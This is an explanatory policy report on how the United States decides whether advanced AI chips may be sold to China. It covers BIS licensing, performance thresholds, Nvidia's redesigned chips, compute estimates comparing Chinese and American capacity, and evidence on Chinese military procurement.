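# Selling Advanced AI Chips to China: The Decision and Its Politics

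## How the United States decides whether an AI chip may be sold to China

AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors designed for the calculations used to train and run AI models. American companies design most of the best ones. China is one of the largest potential markets for these chips and also the main strategic rival of the United States. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to sell their more powerful AI chips to China. BIS has since tightened and loosened the terms several times.

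An official reviewing a sale has to decide which chips may be sold, how many, to whom and on what terms, and these decisions depend on one another. A few thousand older chips for an online retailer may add little to what China can already do. A few hundred thousand of the same chip may matter a great deal, and so may a few thousand that end up in a military research institute. An official might also refuse the sale of a powerful chip unless the buyer agrees to inspections.

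As of December 2026, BIS accepts applications to sell China the H200, a strong chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation, but Nvidia has stopped shipping it. Colette Kress, the company's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the previous quarter and had no current plans to sell more. She gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Congress is close to barring sales of the next generation, Blackwell, by law.

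### What the chips do, and why numbers matter

An ordinary processor works through varied instructions a few at a time, while an accelerator does little besides multiply and add numbers, many thousands at once. That suits AI because a language model is in practice a file of billions of numbers, called weights, and nearly all the work of using it is multiplying those weights by other numbers.

Training sets a model's weights. Developers run huge quantities of text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce it, repeating this for weeks or months. They spread the work for a large model across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the chips need fast links to each other as well as fast arithmetic.

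Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, strains a different part of the machine. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and for each one the chip has to read the weights out of its memory. Take a model with 70 billion weights at one byte each, or 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 moves 3.35 terabytes a second from memory, so it can read the whole model about 48 times a second, and a single user gets at most about 48 tokens a second. The H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed but moves 4 terabytes a second, which raises the ceiling to about 57. (The example flatters the H20. An operator who serves many users at once reads the weights once for the whole batch, and then arithmetic speed counts again.)

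US officials measure a chip's arithmetic speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly its peak trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It performs half as many on 16-bit numbers, but multiplying by bit length gives the same TPP, which is why the formula includes it.

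The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, so about seven of them match one H100 in peak arithmetic. Developers split both training and inference across many machines, so a buyer can make up for weak chips by using more of them, though this takes more electricity, networking and engineering time. A limit on chip quality alone therefore leaves a gap. The newest American rule, which covers renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad, counts both quality and quantity. Its threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

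### Who makes them

Nvidia, AMD and Google design their accelerators in the United States but do not manufacture them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. TSMC also does much of the packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory on a single base.

That memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. China has accelerator designers, chiefly Huawei, and a chip manufacturer, SMIC, but it has had trouble making HBM in quantity, so BIS restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024.

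Washington can restrict the sale of a chip made in Taiwan with Korean memory partly because of the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on American tools, so the rule is very broad. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for AI chips when it revised the regulations in November 2026.

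### How a licence decision works

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated much of its authority over exports to the President. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) gives the history. Modern controls began in 1940 with military equipment. In 1949 Congress gave them three purposes that still shape the debate: protecting domestic supplies, advancing foreign policy and guarding national security. Later statutes had expiry dates, and when one lapsed in 2001, presidents kept the system going under emergency powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which has no expiry date, ended that reliance on emergency powers and is the legal basis for every chip rule that follows.

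ECRA covers "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. An exporter first finds its product's entry on the Commerce Control List, which has a separate entry for AI chips, 3A090. If the entry requires a licence, the exporter applies to BIS and names the product, the quantity, the buyer and the intended use.

BIS passes applications to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which have 30 days under a 1995 executive order to recommend approval or refusal. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee whose chair, a Commerce official, makes the decision. A department that objects can appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, who vote, then to Cabinet members, and finally to the President. The order allows 90 days for the whole process, not counting time spent waiting for answers from the applicant. According to the Congressional Research Service, ECRA also requires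 reviewers to assess the export's effect on the American defence industry and to examine any foreign ownership of the recipient.

The chance of getting a license depends heavily on which review policy applies. Under a presumption of denial, reviewers refuse an application unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its merits, without that presumption. Neither policy guarantees a result, but the choice between them also affects how many companies apply. When the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the H200 from the first policy to the second in January 2026, it predicted in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) that it would receive about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. A single application can cover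 many thousands of chips.

A sale can be refused because of who the buyer is, whatever the chip. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, institutes and individuals that it treats as a risk to national security or foreign policy. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury can add a name by majority vote but can remove one only unanimously. Suppliers may need a licence to sell a listed organisation goods that other Chinese customers can buy without one, and reviewers often start from a presumption of denial. Huawei has been on the list since 2019.

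Two features of the law let the government change export policy quickly. ECRA exempts export rules from the usual duty to publish a draft and take comments first, so the January 2026 rule took effect on the day it was published. BIS can also tell a single company by letter that a particular product now needs a licence, without publishing a rule.

President Donald Trump announced a 25% fee on H200 sales, according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' analyses. The fee is legally delicate because the Constitution forbids the government to tax exports.

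Formally, BIS and its partner departments decide, but on the biggest decisions the White House has often led and BIS has followed. Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales. Five weeks later, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) presented the BIS rule as following from that announcement. In November 2026, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's security staff, had written the remote-access rule BIS was issuing. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (quoted in Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

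Staff may also face pressure over individual licences. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three unnamed people allege that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pushed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

### How each limit shaped the next chip

In August 2022 BIS told Nvidia by letter that it would need licences to sell its two best accelerators, the A100 and the new H100, to China. The general rule followed on 7 October. It covered only chips that both scored at least 4,800 on the scale BIS now calls TPP and had links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 scores 4,992 and has links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so BIS evidently set the thresholds to include it.

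The new entry required a licence only for chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia avoided it by slowing the links between chips, which hurt performance less than slowing the chips' processing would have. Within about a month it was offering China the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes a second and its processing speed unchanged. It did the same to the H100 in 2023 and sold the result as the H800. Slower links hamper training, but good engineers can work around much of the handicap by changing what the chips send each other and when. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

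BIS closed that route on 17 October 2023 by dropping the link condition, so that a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls. It also added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop designers from avoiding the controls by selling the same technology as smaller chips. A lower tier covered some mid-range chips, including many with a TPP of at least 2,400 and others with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2.

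Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP is 2,368, just under 2,400, and its area is about 814 square millimetres, giving it a density of 2.9. The 2023 limits did not cover memory bandwidth and no longer covered link speed, so Nvidia gave the H20 more memory bandwidth than the H100 and restored the full-speed links. The resulting chip was poor for training but good for inference, which was becoming a larger share of AI companies' hardware use.

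| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Met both 2022 conditions |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Below the 2022 link condition |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 | Met both 2022 conditions |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 | Below the 2022 link condition |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Below the 2023 TPP and density limits |
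| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 | Above the 2023 limits; open to case-by-case review since January 2026 |

The figures come from Nvidia's published specifications, with TPP worked out from them.

In April 2025 the government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China with a letter requiring a licence, this time because of the chip's memory bandwidth and link speed. It agreed to allow sales again that summer. Nvidia also planned to sell China a cut-down Blackwell chip, the B30A, but the White House refused to allow it in November 2025.

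Nvidia had three times designed a chip for China to fit just under limits set by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In its January 2026 rule, BIS instead set the limits around chips that already existed. The rule allows case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which BIS names as an example alongside the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes a second. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, which prevents companies from designing new chips for China to fit the limits.

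### The decisions in order

The controls so far have been regulations, which an administration can rewrite at short notice; a statute would be harder to undo. House negotiators have put three export-control bills into the final text of the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The table also includes the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for licensing AI chips worldwide that BIS dropped before enforcing it.

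| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS requires licences for chips that meet both a processing and a link-speed condition |
| November 2022 | Nvidia offers the A800 in China |
| March 2023 | Nvidia announces the H800 |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS drops the link-speed condition and adds performance density |
| Early 2024 | Nvidia begins selling the H20 in China |
| 2 December 2024 | BIS restricts exports of HBM to China |
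| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule |
| April 2025 | The government tells Nvidia that the H20 needs a licence, and sales stop |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule (Morrison Foerster) |
| July 2025 | The government tells Nvidia that it will license the H20; the first licences follow in August |
| November 2025 | The White House refuses to allow sales of the B30A, a Blackwell chip |
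| 8 December 2025 | Trump announces that approved Chinese customers may buy the H200 |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia discloses that it has stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China (Reuters) |
| 19 November 2026 | The remote-access rule takes effect (Morrison Foerster) |
| 9 December 2026 | Three export-control bills are in the House's final defence bill, which Congress has yet to pass (The Business Times) |

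## Estimating how much computing power a sale would add

An official reviewing an application to sell China 50,000 H200s can estimate the computing power they would add by multiplying the speed of one chip by the number sold, then comparing the total with what China already has or could make itself. Analysts disagree about which speed to use, and their figures for China are much rougher than their figures for the United States.

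### The power of one chip

TPP is peak speed multiplied by bit length. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, explains in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that if a chip supports several number formats, only the one that gives the largest result counts, and that the speed must be the "dense" figure. Nvidia's data sheets often lead with a figure twice as high, which applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip.

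The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and therefore the same TPP, 15,832. This is 6.7 times the H20's TPP, but the H200 has only 1.2 times the H20's memory bandwidth. So a Chinese lab that wants to train models gains far more from switching from the H20 to the H200 than one that mostly runs them.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillions of operations a second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Rough price |
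|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 4.0 | $11,500 |
| H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 4.8 | $24,000 |
| B30A | 6,750 at 4 bits | 27,000 | 4.0 | $20,000 |
| B300 | 13,500 at 4 bits | 54,000 | 8.0 | $40,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 780 at 16 bits | 12,500 | 3.2 | $21,000 |

The prices are the least reliable figures in the table. The B300 price comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, and the H20 price comes from IFP, which also estimates that the B30A has about half the speed and half the price of a B300. The H200 and 910C prices are inferred from IFP's findings that the H200 offers about as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300 and 32% more than the 910C.

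Huawei's 910C looks close to the H200 in this table. Its speed is derived from SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, which reports that a system of 384 of the chips can perform 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. But this peak speed overstates the chip's performance in practice. In *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) cites researchers at DeepSeek, who found that the 910C actually performs only 60% as well as an H100. Part of the problem is its software, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as bug-prone and poorly documented.

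### Why cost can matter more than speed

A lab can make up for slower chips by building a larger cluster, so its limit is how much computing speed it gets per dollar spent on chips, networking and electricity.

IFP estimated that a Chinese lab could use H200s to match an American B300 training cluster for about 50% more money, and its published inputs show where the figure comes from. A server with eight B300s performs 36,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and one with eight H200s performs 16,000, so the lab needs 2.25 H200 servers for every B300 server. Going by rental prices, those servers cost 23% more. Networking costs rise with the number of chips, so they go up 2.25 times, and the electricity bill goes up by about half. In a typical American cluster, servers account for 71% of the cost, networking for 19% and energy for 10%:

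0.71 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.52 ≈ 1.45

That is a 45% premium, which IFP rounds to 50%. At that premium, the H200 cluster delivers about 70% as much training compute per dollar. A government that wanted its labs to keep up could afford to cover the difference.

The result depends on the number format. FP8 and FP4 store each number in 8 and 4 bits. Using fewer bits speeds up arithmetic and reduces the data to be moved, but makes rounding errors larger. Hopper chips can calculate in FP8 but not FP4. Blackwell chips can use both, and a B300 runs three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8. If American labs learn to train in FP4, by the same calculation the Chinese lab would need 6.75 servers for every American one and pay more than four times as much. When IFP wrote, it knew of no flagship model trained in FP4 and said it was an open question whether labs would manage to train one.

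TPP makes number formats look more interchangeable than they are. The B300's score is 36,000 in FP8 and 54,000 in FP4, and its TPP is the higher of the two, even for a buyer who never uses FP4.

The comparison is more complicated for inference. An H200 can store a model's weights in FP4 and still calculate in FP8, which halves the data it has to read from memory and so gives it much of the benefit of FP4. Nvidia advertises some Blackwell systems as 30 times better than the H200 at inference. IFP attributes a factor of 2 to running Blackwell in FP4 and the H200 in FP8, a factor of 3.5 to the tight links among 72 Blackwells (H200 servers link only eight chips), and a factor of 2.5 to price. Dividing 30 by all three leaves a factor of about 1.7.

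The 1.7 figure favors the H200 because it assumes that Chinese engineers could link H200s in larger groups than Nvidia now supports. Industry experts told IFP that without these larger groups, the H200 would be 2.5 to 5 times less cost-effective on typical large "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only a few of their many parts.

### The Institute for Progress forecast

IFP published its study on 7 December 2025, the day before Trump announced he would allow H200 sales. The study estimated the American compute advantage, meaning the ratio of American to Chinese AI compute, and counted only chips made in 2026.

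IFP started from a model it had built for an earlier report on Blackwell sales. IFP projected that Chinese factories, short of both processors and HBM, would produce 1–2% as much AI compute as American companies. Chinese buyers would spend as much on H200s as IFP had expected them to spend on B30As, but they would get only 70% as much compute for the money. Beijing would add up to $15 billion in subsidies, and China would also get some smuggled Blackwells. Where chip supply was tight, Chinese orders would divert some production from Blackwells meant for American buyers.

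IFP ran nine scenarios and measured the computing power in each in B300s, once using FP8 (8-bit) arithmetic and once using FP4 (4-bit). It assumed that about 70% of American compute could use 4-bit arithmetic, counting all of Nvidia's and half of Google's. For China, it assumed that only smuggled Blackwells could.

| American advantage in compute made in 2026 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
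| Unrestricted H200 sales, lowest Chinese purchases | 4.0 times | 6.7 times |
| Unrestricted H200 sales, highest Chinese purchases | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |

The study is slightly inconsistent about the last two rows. Its summary gives a single range of 6.7 to 1.2, but the lowest figure in the body is 1.3. The body also labels both the 4.0–1.3 and 6.7–2.1 ranges as FP4 results. The table applies that label only to 6.7–2.1, on the assumption that the other use is a slip. The baseline supports this reading. If 70% of American compute triples in speed, the total rises to 2.4 times its original level, and 21 times 2.4 is about 50, close to the published 49.

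Unrestricted sales would thus have cut the American advantage by a factor of 5 to 23. The factor of 23 comes from assuming that China buys as many H200s as it plausibly could.

### Chinese output, and how the forecasts have held up

Sales in 2026 are ending the year much closer to IFP's no-exports case than to any of its others. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that none had been sold by 24 February. Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in one quarter, equivalent to about 100,000 H200s at the price above.

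IFP's estimate of Chinese production was a little low. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because the chips differ in speed, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, counting an H100 or an H200 as one. Huawei's output is then 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's is 23 million, a ratio of 26 to 1. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) rounds this to 25. If Nvidia accounts for 63% of American output, as IFP assumed, Huawei alone produces about 2.4% as much as all American companies combined, and smaller Chinese designers add to that.

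Huawei beat the forecast mainly by working around the shortage of HBM. Half of its 2026 chips are a new model, the Ascend 950PR, that probably uses slower and more plentiful memory. Epoch AI thinks many of the rest use stockpiled foreign HBM, and estimates that Chinese-made HBM would support only about 240,000 chips. The Ascend 950 can also calculate in FP4, at twice its FP8 speed, which IFP had assumed Huawei's chips could not do.

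McGuire, writing in the same month as IFP, gave two estimates of Huawei's output, one in line with the highest public forecasts and one twice as high.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 chips | 1 million | 2 million | Under 3%, falling to 1% in 2027 |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 chips | 2 million | 4 million | 5%, then 4%, then 2% |
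| Epoch AI | 800,000 chips | 1.5 million | | Under 4% in 2026 |

McGuire called the high case for Huawei's production very aggressive, but Epoch AI's current estimate for 2025 matches it exactly, and its estimate for 2026 is halfway between the two cases. Huawei remains a small producer in every row of the table, which limits how much the choice of estimate matters.

McGuire also estimated that if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, China would get more compute than it could make in any single year until 2028 or 2029. In CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, he wrote that the sale would at least triple the compute China could add in 2026. Epoch AI's later forecast supports his estimates. It projects that with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei would produce around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, a third of what those H200s would have supplied.

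One of his comparisons is out of date. If four Chinese companies had split the 3 million chips equally, each would have had 750,000, enough for a data centre almost three times as powerful as any then running. A year later, the same number of chips would make a site about half the size of the largest American one.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Production estimates depend on a series of guesses about factories, so it helps to also estimate compute from data centres that can be photographed. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the campus's compute mostly from satellite images.

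Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units on the roofs to work out how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, 286 megawatts in all. Coloured blurs over some of the fans showed that the fans were turning, and Cottier and Bye judged that three of the buildings were in use. They assumed that each building held the chips Huawei was selling four months before the building opened. That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000.

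Horinger had about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That figure has since fallen to 5.5%, with Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page, updated on 27 November. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page, the fourth building should raise the Chinese site to 104,000 H100-equivalents by late December, and a fifth should raise it to 141,000 in early 2028.

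Horinger may not be China's largest site for long, if it is now. Cottier and Bye found two others that probably match or slightly exceed it. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes a reported site built entirely on Chinese chips, part of which was running by July. If the full gigawatt delivered as much compute per megawatt as Horinger does, the site would hold about 480,000 H100-equivalents. That would be a third of Colossus 2's compute, compared with 5.5% for Horinger, but filling the site would take more than half of Huawei's output for the year.

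### A worked example: 879,868 chips

BIS approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). We can estimate how many B300s that equals by assuming that all of the chips were H200s, although an AMD MI325X would count for about a third more and an H20 for much less.

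| Basis of comparison | One H200, in B300s | 879,868 H200s, in B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 0.60 | 528,000 |
| Speed, both chips in FP8 | 0.44 | 387,000 |
| TPP | 0.29 | 258,000 |
| Speed, H200 in FP8 and B300 in FP4 | 0.15 | 129,000 |

The answers differ by a factor of four, but none is wrong. The sensible figure is 387,000 for a lab that trains in FP8, as most leading labs did when the sales were approved. The bandwidth row is a better guide for a company that mainly runs finished models for users.

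The approved chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so delivering them all within the year would have doubled the supply. If Huawei's chips fall short of their stated speed, as DeepSeek found, the deliveries would have more than doubled it. The approved chips have 11 times the computing power of Horinger, or 60% of that of Colossus 2, and equal about two weeks of Nvidia's output. Supporters of sales will probably quote the accurate two-week figure, and opponents the equally accurate doubling.

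How the chips are divided among companies also matters, because training works best with all the chips in one place. Tencent's share of the approvals, 150,000 chips, would be enough for a site nearly twice the size of Horinger. The same number split among 50 companies would serve many customers but would not train a leading model.

EconoTimes reports in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips* (2026) that the records mark the chips as approved but not shipped. The computing power that reached China under these licences is probably a good deal smaller than the approved total.

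### Does more compute mean better models?

These estimates would matter little if China could build equally good models with far fewer chips, and there is some evidence that it can. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, despite the American lead in chips. They have not quite done so. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang estimates that the leading American labs are six to nine months ahead and have about seven times as much compute.

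Those two numbers are inconsistent if model quality depends only on compute. McGuire reports that the compute used to train the most advanced models has grown about 4.2 times a year. At that pace, a lag of six to nine months means having a half to a third as much compute, while having one-seventh as much would mean a lag of about 16 months. The calculation is crude, since no lab trains on a whole country's chips, but Chinese labs are evidently getting more from their compute than the amount alone would suggest.

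Some of that comes from efficient training. The standard example is DeepSeek's V3, which was trained on weakened H800s. Distillation also helps, because a lab that trains its model on a stronger model's answers picks up abilities that took someone else a great deal of compute to develop.

Chips still matter with both methods. American labs can also adopt published efficiency tricks and apply them to many more chips. Distillation requires a better model to learn from, so it helps a lab follow closely but not get ahead, and American companies can try to block it. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may slip to nine months behind, partly because of a crackdown on distillation and partly because of the chip controls. If the crackdown works, Chinese labs will have to replace what they lose with their own compute, and each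 H200 will be worth more to them.

A finished model also needs chips to run on, and there the link between compute and results is much tighter. Twice the chips can serve roughly twice the users, or let the same users' AI agents work for longer. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) argues that this will also improve the models themselves, because a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. Parrack puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one and regards it as worth more than a few months' lead in research. He also considers the awkward objection that China might pool its compute in a single effort while American companies continue to divide theirs.

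China's own chips are harder to judge for training. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. Meituan, another Chinese company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible. If Meituan is right, China's shortage of good training chips is less severe than DeepSeek's experience suggests, and H200s would mainly add to the country's training capacity rather than give it a new ability.

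### The assumption that matters most

The estimate depends most on how many chips are delivered. The next table starts from Epoch AI's figures for 2026 and adds different numbers of H200s to Huawei's output.

| H200s delivered in 2026 | Huawei's output plus H200s (H100-equivalents) | Nvidia's output as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 million | 26 |
| 100,000 (roughly $2.4 billion worth) | 0.98 million | 23 |
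| 879,868 (all those approved by May) | 1.76 million | 13 |
| 3 million (McGuire's scenario) | 3.88 million | 6 |
| 3.4 million (all those requested by May) | 4.28 million | 5 |

Switching between FP8 and FP4 changes IFP's ratios by a factor of about two. Here the quantity alone changes the ratio by a factor of five, and BIS can control quantity directly through its licences.

The world's stock of AI compute has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A shipment delayed by a year therefore adds less than a third as much, relative to that stock, as it would have on time.

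The table also assumes that imported chips would not replace any Chinese ones. If Chinese companies bought H200s in place of Huawei's Ascends, the sale would add less computing power. That seems unlikely for now, because Huawei can sell everything it makes. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has put off selling abroad for that reason. The table does not cover whether imports would weaken Huawei in the longer run.

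The largest unknown is how much compute China already uses outside its borders. Chinese companies can rent American chips in foreign data centres, including Blackwells, which they are not allowed to buy. There is no public figure for how much they rent, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* suggests that the US government does not have one either. Every ratio in this section excludes rented chips. If Chinese labs rent the equivalent of a million H100s, then Huawei's output for the year is less than half of their supply, and the 879,868 approved chips would raise that supply by about 47% rather than doubling it.

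## Judging what Chinese buyers would use the chips for

Reviewers have to decide whether to believe an applicant's stated use, and how much it matters. Opponents of sales worry about four uses: military work, spying and hacking, training better Chinese models, and running Chinese cloud services that compete abroad. These need very different numbers of chips. A weapons laboratory can do useful work with 16 chips, while a company training a leading model wants tens of thousands, so a limit that prevents one use may have no effect on another.

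### Military use

Most of the public evidence comes from tenders, in which units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, invite companies to bid for work. WireScreen, a company that traces the ownership of Chinese businesses, analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 for *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). More than 540 of the records named a particular accelerator. The A100 appeared in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. Requests continued after each round of controls. The buyers included the Air Force, the Cyberspace Force and the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles.

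WireScreen concluded that the PLA had been acquiring the chips, but the tenders do not support so strong a claim. According to The Wire China, they do not establish whether any controlled chips reached the military. WireScreen itself found failed tenders and supplier shortages.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes what some units wanted the chips for. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested 16 H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, which probably means how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. Two months later another tender was for a server with H20s, which Nvidia could then sell only with a licence, to run a simulation that might help in designing weapons. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American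 AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, but they could not tell how much of it the PLA uses. Many tenders also required Chinese technology.

Nvidia replies that an army needs few chips and would be foolish to depend on a rival's. In The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*, its spokesman said that China had "more than enough domestic chips" for military purposes, "with millions to spare". The figure of millions is doubtful, since Huawei is expected to make only about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. But the quantities in the tenders support the claim that the military needs few chips. The largest contract that WireScreen documented, for a 474-server cluster at the National University of Defense Technology, was worth about $55 million. Even if all of that had gone on H200s, at roughly $24,000 each, it would have bought only about 2,300, or 0.3% of the number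 that BIS approved for Chinese companies in six months.

Small purchases are also hard to stop. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) includes a contract for four A100s that a state telecommunications institute awarded to a supplier outside Nvidia's authorised network. If *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) is right that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, the PLA has a large supply to draw on. Controls may make its chips more expensive and slower to arrive, but they are unlikely to leave it without any.

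Supporters of controls answer that the PLA can benefit from chips it never buys. McFaul and Bresnick found PLA tenders for systems built on models from civilian companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, which trained its models on American-designed chips. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, flight-path analysis and comparing images. Others wanted DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles, or to support propaganda and "psychological attack".

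Civilian data centres can serve the military too. WireScreen describes a contract worth 20 million yuan, about $2.8 million, under which the PLA's logistics force buys computing time from a commercial company, Paratera. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, that would rent 160 chips for a year. The chips stay where they are and the army sends its work to them, so customs officers have nothing to intercept. Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* likewise argues that selling only to approved companies probably would not prevent military use, given Beijing's policy of combining civilian and military development.

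This answer is persuasive, but it weakens the case for vetting buyers as well as the case for selling. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, so the PLA can download them regardless of what a chip buyer has promised BIS. Much of the military risk therefore depends on how good Chinese civilian models become, which depends on the total number of chips sold. An official could reject every buyer with army ties and still do little to reduce that risk.

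### What the Pentagon's list adds

Officials can also consult the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list after a section of a defence law. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to the list. Tencent had been on the list since 2025, according to Fortune (2026). All four had received approval to buy American AI chips, some companies before the Pentagon listed them, as Inquisitr reported.

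A place on the Pentagon's 1260H list is weaker evidence of military use than it may seem. BNN Bloomberg's *Alibaba sues the U.S. Defense Department* (2026) explains that Congress asked for the names of companies the Chinese military controls and those the Pentagon believes have contributed to China's defence industry. The 188 names therefore range from state arms makers to private technology companies. The June additions included makers of solar panels, batteries and display screens, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). Alibaba is suing to be removed, arguing that its designation has "no basis in fact or law".

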